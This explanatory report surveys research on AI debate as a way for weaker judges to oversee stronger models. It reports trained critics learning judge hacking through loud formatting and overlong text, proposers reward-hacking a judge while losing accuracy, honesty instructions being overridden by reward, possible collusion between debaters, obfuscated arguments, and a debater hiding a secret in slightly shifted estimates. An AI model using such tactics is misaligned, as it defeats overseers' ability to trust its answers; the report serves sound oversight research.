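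Asking a model directly may be a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy, where the adviser is wrong half the time by design. People in the technology experiment were right 59% of the time after a debate, while the leading models that Carro and colleagues tested were right 85% to 93% of the time on the same questions without one. An overseer who trusted one of those models would do better to ask it directly. The case for debate therefore depends on questions where a model might have a reason to mislead the overseer, and experiments with ordinary factual questions don't show how a model would behave in that situation.

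### Voting and discussion

If a single judge tends to keep her first answer, several judges might correct one another. After their experiment was over, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

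The researchers report that voting gave the largest gains of any method with several judges, but part of that gain comes from taking a majority. If three independent judges each improve from 45% to 60% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 43% to 65%, so an individual gain of 15 points becomes a gain of 22. In the experiment, individuals gained 13 points and the votes gained 19. Another set of people reached 63% after a debate without voting, so the final accuracy of the votes was not unusual.

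Discussion did not help either. In one condition, two to four people who had read the same debate talked about it online for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. An overseer who relied on that confidence would trust their judgments more after the discussion, even though they were no more accurate.

Confidence before any discussion was more useful, though still limited. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, and their judgements made up 28% of the total. Confidence was a much better guide in Khan's experiment with hidden stories.

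### Giving models false beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the technology experiment with language models as judges. These models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers also told them to hold either the true general belief or the false one. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No belief given | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
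|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

When the models were given no belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after a debate. Small open models did worse, and the accuracy of Google's Gemma fell from 72% to 48%. The order of the arguments strongly influenced these models. Meta's Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42% when it came second.

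Debate corrected few of the models that had a false belief, and it made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 less accurate. People who started with a wrong general belief did much better, with accuracy rising from 20% to 44% in the main debate condition. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the models were told to answer from the assigned viewpoint and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its original answer may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

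### Panels of identical models

The researchers also put model judges on panels. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, but some copies had the true general belief and others the false one. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, they discussed it for three rounds. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority.

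In uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. This is the opposite of what we would expect if true answers were easier to defend. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

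This could mean that false arguments were more persuasive, which would weaken the case for debate. It could also mean that copies with a false belief were less willing to give it up, perhaps because they treated it as a role to play. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may not be real. It is safer to conclude that the size of the majority influenced these judges more than which answer was true.

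Requiring uniform panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44% during the discussion. Adding more judges did not help. A likely reason, according to *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, is that good judges make mostly the same mistakes. Its best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and letting the judges argue with one another lowered accuracy.

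Panels that mixed models from different companies did better. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time if they started with the false belief, and gave it up 11.1% of the time if they started with the true one. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave the judges on mixed panels different invented backgrounds, such as religions and political parties, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

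## What happens when the judge is a weaker AI and the debaters are trained to win?

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can give. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind note that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too much for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use existing AI systems to judge the training of the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. The judge would then be weaker than the debaters, and the debaters would have learned what wins from many earlier verdicts.

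### Judges that see everything

Model judges let researchers test debate on many more questions than people could judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as debaters and four models as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't read, as in the story experiments. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, code and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

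Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat the judge's own unaided answers when there was an article to quote, except with the weakest judge. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, results against this harder baseline were mixed, as the table shows for the five text-only sets.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
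|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.04) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to benefit much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so its result provides little evidence about overseeing a stronger system. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, and they gained little or nothing from the debates.

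More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate mainly when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew with the debaters' skill only on those questions, which suggests that Khan's similar finding depended on this information gap. All of these models are several generations old, so the results are better evidence about which comparisons matter than about what current judges can do.

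The same study tested debaters that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves, which was right 84% of the time on the five text-only sets. A lone adviser that chose its own answer convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser, and the weaker judges were less accurate.

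Judge accuracy can be misleading here. A judge that always agreed with an adviser who is right 84% of the time would also be right 84% of the time, but it would reward right and wrong answers equally, so training would not favour the right ones. How strongly training favours right answers depends on how much more often the judge accepts them than wrong ones. The table compares two imaginary judges when 80% of the answers are correct.

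| | Lenient judge | Harsh judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers | 95% | 60% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 85% | 20% |
| Judge accuracy | 79% | 64% |
| Extra chance of reward for a correct answer | 10 points | 40 points |

The harsh judge makes more mistakes, but it gives a model four times as much reason to be correct.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested stronger models without an information gap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After further replies, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The proposer chooses its own answer, so a lone adviser in this experiment doesn't have to lie half the time.

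*When does debate help a weak judge?* used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and later added mathematics problems. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, while a judge that accepted every solution would score 0.38 if 61% of them were correct.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defence | Debate |
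|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
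| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as successes because debate beat the proposer's defence. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and debate merely avoided that harm. The gain from debate also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the stronger Qwen pair's gain on code fell from 14 points to 7.

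Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the original five pairings on code and logic, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote instead of summarising it. In a review of correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited did their own checking in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

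Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also held or failed together in every pairing, so both may simply reflect how capable the models were. Elasky and colleagues describe a capability floor below which judges summarise arguments or make arithmetic mistakes when they try to check them.

Even a judge above this floor relied heavily on the critic. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. Replies after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference on the pairings where debate helped.

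One reader, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. The critic could endorse a sound solution, so a judge that copied its opinion usually did well. It would be much riskier for a judge to copy the opinion of a debater that is rewarded only for defeating its opponent.

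### What training on verdicts can show

Models that are only prompted to debate keep their trained habits of honesty and helpfulness, but training on the judge's verdicts changes the model itself. If true answers are easier to defend, a model rewarded only for winning should give more correct answers as training continues. Otherwise, it should win more often without becoming more accurate, and may become less accurate. Researchers can find out which happens by using questions with known answers and keeping those answers out of training. This is the most direct test so far of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

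A researcher at Anthropic trained debaters in 2023 without significantly improving judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They assigned each debater a side in debates about stories hidden from the judge. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. Training then made it more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

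The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams. After training, the debater beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates, and judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant also made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story and the consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' decrease was barely statistically significant. Success with the trained judge also predicted success with a different judge, GPT-4o, much better for debaters (a correlation of 0.98) than for consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge, and the debaters something more general.

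Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from refutation:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, but seven of those came from reading a case for each side, even when neither consultant had seen the other's arguments. So the experiment shows that competition can teach a model to present useful evidence, but offers little sign that the judge learned from refutations. The debaters' advantage was that they could read the story. They were much smaller models than the judge, so the experiment did not test a judge that reasons less well than the debaters.

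### Evolving instructions instead of models

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and evolved the instructions they gave it, again with hidden stories. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they pitted the instructions against each other, dropped the worse half of each family, and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment selected instructions that won debates, and another selected pairs that helped the judge find the right answer.

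On new questions, the judge was at least as accurate when debaters used the instructions selected for winning as when they used those selected for truth. This is encouraging, because selection for winning doesn't require anyone to know the answers. But in the example run shown in detail, the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two generations. One run can't establish a trend, but it raises the possibility that a longer contest would favour different tactics from a short one.

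### A proposer, a critic and a fixed judge

Google DeepMind ran the largest training experiment, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe in the full paper, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) works like RLHF, except that an AI model supplies the judgements. Reward hacking means gaining reward through mistakes in how it is awarded, so judge hacking is one form of it.

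The questions were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles:

1. As the proposer, it wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. As the critic, it read the solution and argued against it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
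4. The proposer's reward was the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Six favourable verdicts gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Training then updated the model in both roles, while the judge stayed the same. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The debating model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the experiment had a capability gap but no information gap.

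For comparison, the researchers trained one version without a critic and another on the correct answers. The table shows each version's highest accuracy on problems outside its training set.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the correct answers:

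(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

That is a gain of only about two percentage points. The more important difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable at identifying correct answers. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

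When nobody knows the answers to the questions, a developer training without a critic would see only the reward rising and couldn't tell when to stop.

The proposer also chose its own answers, which removes a limitation of most earlier experiments. It could have learned to give false answers wherever the judge tended to accept them, and something like this happened when there was no critic. With a critic, training did not lower accuracy, although average accuracy can't rule out that the proposer learned to mislead the judge on particular kinds of problem.

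Two other ways of helping the judge failed in this experiment. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the proposer learned to exploit it even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps also made matters worse.

### What the critic learned

The critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also learned to use bold type and capital letters, and to insist that the judge must reject the solution because of a "catastrophic" flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard these tactics as judge hacking. To get their results, the team had to limit how much the critic could write for the judge, though not its private reasoning. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

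The failure without a word limit shows that opposition alone does not favour the truth. If the critic wins almost every time, the proposer has no reason to be correct, because correct and wrong solutions both earn almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the debaters. But a 150-word limit may leave critics too little room to explain some subtle errors.

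A dishonest critic is less alarming than it sounds, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. The critic's attacks need to succeed more often against wrong solutions than correct ones, as with the harsh judge in the earlier example.

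One version of the critic's instructions stated that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training, critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, and those with the honest instructions behaved just like those told to attack. A proposer instructed to give wrong answers also learned during training to ignore this, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. In both cases, the reward overrode the instructions. An AI system with a learned tendency to deceive might be harder to correct than one that is following a prompt to deceive.

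A further experiment tested a critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones separately from its ability to convince a judge. The researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. A critic can therefore learn to identify wrong solutions and still struggle to persuade a weaker judge.

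A model's ability to fool the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than its ability to solve them. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the version trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, but the version trained to please the judge carried over its success with the judge more easily. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

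### Whether replies help

The critic sees the solution before writing, but the proposer has to defend against an attack it hasn't seen. Letting the proposer reply might correct this imbalance. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, because the judge was already performing well. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, training with a reply did best, followed by training with only a critic, then training with no critic. Training with the weakened judge and a reply came close to the accuracy reached with the normal judge and only a critic.

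This seems to conflict with Elasky's finding that replies added nothing, but Elasky's team measured single verdicts, whereas here the replies influenced what the proposer learned over many rounds of training. The replies were still disappointing, since the proposer used many of the critic's loud tactics. The main improvements were in the judge's attention to the mathematics and in the proposer's original solutions.

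### Does the critic need training too?

In preliminary tests at DeepMind, training the proposer against an unchanging critic worked no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the two have to learn together. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). The group imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then shifting the choice towards those that did best with the judge. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic on 28 problems in coding, formal mathematics and visual logic puzzles.

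On the coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic reversed that loss, but choosing the critic's most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. If this holds in real training, the benefit comes from having a critic, and competition between two improving opponents adds little.

That would weaken the case for debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, but Arcadia's test could easily have missed an effect. It used few problems, gave the critic no private reasoning, and could not detect small improvements. It also selected from existing answers instead of training a model, so it couldn't reproduce a trick that a model discovers during training and then applies to every question. DeepMind's experiment involved training, but its comparison with an unchanging critic was preliminary, so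 the question remains open.

Other results depend on the details of the game. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by another team, in which a proposer trained by debate also became better at mathematics, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with unfounded criticisms and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the models, which led the other team to restrict the debaters' reasoning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in another form of debate, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

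A proposer can become more accurate while the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose the critic learns to attack every solution, so that the judge accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct work, but a correct solution is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. If the critic becomes so effective that this difference disappears, training no longer favors correct solutions.

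### How much the training results establish

DeepMind's result is the best evidence so far that debate judged by a weaker model can reward truth when the debaters are trained to win, but it is narrow. The researchers ran the version without a critic three times, debate four times and the version with correct answers once. They also warn that their estimate of the chance that debate was truly better (99.9%) is too high, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

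Mathematics is also unusually easy to judge in one respect, because each problem has one definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect in tasks that involve values or ambiguous standards. But their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right even when the reasoning was faulty, so after spotting a bad step it might have had to solve the whole problem itself. Debate might work better if the judge only had to decide whether a particular step was valid.

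Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. Two systems that were already misaligned might cooperate to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to begin debate training while a model is still unlikely to do this. They see checking the finished system as a later use of debate.

### People have not faced these debaters

None of these training experiments used human judges, although Arnesen's judge had learned from people's verdicts. In Khan's experiment, people judged arguments that the researchers had selected for persuasiveness, and in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, they judged debaters that had been instructed but not trained. The gains in those two studies may not carry over to debaters that have had thousands of chances to learn what a particular audience accepts.

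The closest evidence on how people would respond to such debaters comes from Liu and colleagues, who added biased arguments to debates. People sided with the biased debater in 62% of the 196 verdicts on these debates that came with a written explanation. None of the main kinds of reason they gave protected them from the bias. The researchers supplied the tricks themselves, whereas training would select for the ones that work best.

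Without an opponent to argue back, a model can learn from human feedback to mislead people. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF encouraged convincing but wrong answers. An opponent might prevent this with human judges, as it partly did with DeepMind's model judge, or the opponent might learn its own ways to exploit them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training debaters against a model judge, then showing people debates from before and after the training. If the training taught debaters to make the truth easier to recognise, people should judge the later debates more accurately.

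## Can the false side win with arguments the judge cannot check?

A refutation helps a judge only if the honest debater can find the flaw in the false argument and the judge can follow the explanation. Sceptics of AI debate doubt both. Some point out that a liar can build an argument so large that even an expert opponent can't find the flaw. Others expect judges to prefer a simple falsehood to a complicated truth.

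### Simple falsehoods and long refutations

One sceptical argument starts from public discourse, where simple and appealing falsehoods often beat truths that take longer to explain. A one-sentence claim about economics may take a chapter to refute. A longer argument also gives an opponent more to attack, and an audience that loses confidence in one part may reject the whole.

Competition between debaters doesn't by itself stop the false side from winning with arguments the judge can't check. If customers expect to enjoy each lollipop three times as much as they really will, even an efficient market will supply more lollipops than they would want if they knew how much they'd enjoy them. Similarly, debate will produce whatever arguments work best on the judge, and able debaters will exploit any gap between what persuades her and what is true.

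One could reply that debate, unlike public discourse, narrows to one disputed point at a time. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, give a question that can test this. If an ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts?

It stays the same. A liar could say that it falls, because the bubble takes up space and the air escapes. That takes one sentence and sounds right. The honest debater needs three steps:

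1. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water.
2. The air weighs almost nothing, so the ice cube weighs the same as the water it melts into.
3. The melted water therefore exactly fills the space that the ice took up below the surface.

In an ordinary argument, the liar could ignore these steps and repeat that the bubble takes up space, but in a debate that narrows to a single step, he has to say which one is wrong. If he picks the first, the judge only has to decide whether floating objects push aside their own weight in water, a fact the judge can look up in a physics textbook.

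But the liar chooses which step to attack. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject one true step in twenty, and the liar can tell which ones. A three-step explanation then has a 14% chance of containing a step he can exploit, and a twenty-step explanation has a 64% chance. So narrowing the debate to one step makes a long explanation much easier to defend only if the judge is very reliable on single steps.

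### Debates about physics

Narrowing also has to be enforced, as Barnes and colleagues learned at OpenAI in 2019. They had people debate short, tricky physics questions like the one about the ice cube. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other a clearly worse one. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Early debates, in which people could write what they liked, did not work well enough even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers kept changing the rules to block the dishonest debaters' tactics.

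| What dishonest debaters did | Rule added in response |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Both sides list their claims and objections, and the next round covers only one objection |
| Used vague wording, then claimed to have meant whatever suited them | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement |
| Made true claims that together suggested the wrong answer | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |

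The second rule suits AI systems because developers can copy them. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer in place of a copy. A debater who hadn't decided what a statement meant would then risk contradicting himself.

These rules helped, but they also exposed a problem that the researchers could not fix.

### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't say which step is wrong.

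The prime-counting example from the original case for debate avoided this problem because Bob could tell which of Alice's counts was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims an enormous number has no factors other than itself and one. Bob can use a quick test to learn that it does have other factors, but the test doesn't find them, and finding them could take more computation than anyone has. Alice splits her claim in two, saying that there are no factors below some point and none above it. Bob knows that at least one half is false but not which. If he guesses, Alice splits that half again.

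Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard, so his failure to find one proves nothing. But they also give a general method for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related statement that has about an even chance of being true, then claims that it is true and that, if it is true, her answer follows. In formal logic, exactly one of these claims must be false, but her opponent can't tell which without knowing whether the statement is true. She then defends each claim in the same way, with new statements. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

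The honest debater can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step she checks is correct.

Even a judge who reasons perfectly learns little from checking a few steps of a long argument. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that one of an argument's 1,024 steps is false, and she has time to check 20 of them at random. If all 20 are correct, she should lower that chance only to 49.5%. If the argument instead failed only when a third of its steps were false, 20 random checks would miss the problem about 3 times in 10,000. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support arguments that are fairly small or robust enough to survive a few errors, but they believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

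An expert can know an answer and be unable to defend it to a layperson, because experts often rely on concepts and intuitions built up from many examples. A physicist may see at once that a problem has a certain answer, but a layperson who lacks her concepts needs a longer argument that doesn't rely on them. The physicist may never have thought the problem through that way, in which case her expertise doesn't help her find an error in someone else's long argument.

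The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been laid out. The debaters disagreed very little on the final claims. In the largest disagreement, one gave a claim a probability of almost 100% and the other gave it 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so some of these arguments may have been weaker than they looked. Later research hasn't settled the question, and Irving considers its experiments too underpowered to detect the problem. The successful experiments that hid a story from the judge aren't evidence against the problem, since the debaters could usually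 refute a false answer by quoting a passage.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make debaters write out their arguments in full. For example, a programmer would have to document how each part of a program works and why, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge and the debaters can ignore most of the argument.

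Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different solution, which is to stop requiring the opponent to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes an argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of it is to be true. If Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, for example by claiming that a program works. Bob gives a probability that it does. Alice earns a small initial reward that depends on how far Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
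2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply about the original claim. If they imply a higher or lower figure than Bob first gave, and Alice predicted the direction, she gains in proportion to the difference. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses.
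5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it for higher stakes.
6. The last subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's answer takes the place of Bob's probabilities in the final comparison.

Suppose Bob gives the program a 30% chance of working, Alice says this is too low, and Bob's own probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. Alice then gains 0.6 times that round's stake. Bob's best defence is to be consistent and accurate, and to say when he doesn't know something.

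Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob has to choose one to challenge, and nine times out of ten he chooses a true one and loses. Under the new rules, he says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but once in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

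Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, for any argument a dishonest prover makes, some estimator can hold the prover's average gain close to zero without using vastly more computation than the prover does. Second, an honest prover can expect at least a certain minimum reward, however the estimator behaves. A developer could therefore look at the prover's average reward after training to see whether the prover had learned to answer correctly.

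The second guarantee assumes that the prover knows the answer to every subclaim in her argument and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, so lower values of ρ are better.

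| Argument | ρ | Most doubt about the conclusion if each part is 10% doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies find that a drug works (two-thirds of them do) | 4 | 40% |
| A chain of ten steps that must all be true | 10 | 100% |

The first row is an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the second follows from their definition. If exactly one of the ten steps is always false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each step has only a 10% chance of being false but the chain always fails. A dishonest estimator could claim this about a chain whose steps are all true, and the honest prover could show only that the estimator was slightly wrong about each step.

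The stakes can make up for this, since each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before. But the guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as ρ grows. In a debate with four rounds, it is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator therefore has to be about 39 times as accurate when ρ is 10 to stop a liar from earning as much as the guaranteed reward, which takes roughly 1,500 times as much computation according to the formula in the proof. The required computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims in each step, so the prover can introduce only a few at a time.

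When no stable argument exists, the prover loses even if she is right. The method therefore fails safely, by rejecting true answers instead of accepting false ones. This may matter little in medicine or law, where conclusions usually rest on several pieces of evidence, but it could be a serious problem in areas such as computer security, where one missed detail ruins the result. Stability has also been hard to define correctly, which led to an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it.

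These theorems are about ideal debaters. They show that a good estimator exists, but training still has to produce one. They also assume that the human judge's answer in the last round is correct, so they don't protect against a judge who is biased about the final subclaim.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat this as a separate assumption. They outline how a developer might use prover-estimator debate to argue that an AI research assistant won't sabotage its work. Their case needs a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and it needs people to answer the final questions reliably enough. They don't think anyone can make the full case convincingly yet, but they are hopeful.

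Irving, who co-wrote both papers, discussed scalable oversight in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman systems to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is partly about institutions, so answering it would require both a better protocol and developers who use it properly.

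### True statements that mislead

Both guarantees concern whether the answer is correct. A debater can defend the correct answer with true statements and still leave the judge with a false impression about something else.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. If it is, a debater could choose to prove it with evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge would rule correctly, but she may also blame the maintenance company. If the real cause was a design flaw, the owner might hire a new company and rebuild the same faulty bridge.

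Ordinary debate training doesn't discourage this, because the reward depends on the verdict and the verdict is right. The training doesn't encourage it either, so the debater would need some other reason to want the judge to believe that maintenance was neglected.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for an earlier debate protocol. One debater works through a long calculation, estimating a probability at each step, and the other can challenge any estimate that is too far off. The first debater has a secret, such as whether maintenance caused the damage. It raises every estimate slightly if the answer is yes and lowers them slightly if it is no. If the shifts are small enough, an honest opponent has no grounds for a challenge, and the first debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the shifts add up, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the information about the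 secret that a reader could extract, until the reader could recover all of it.

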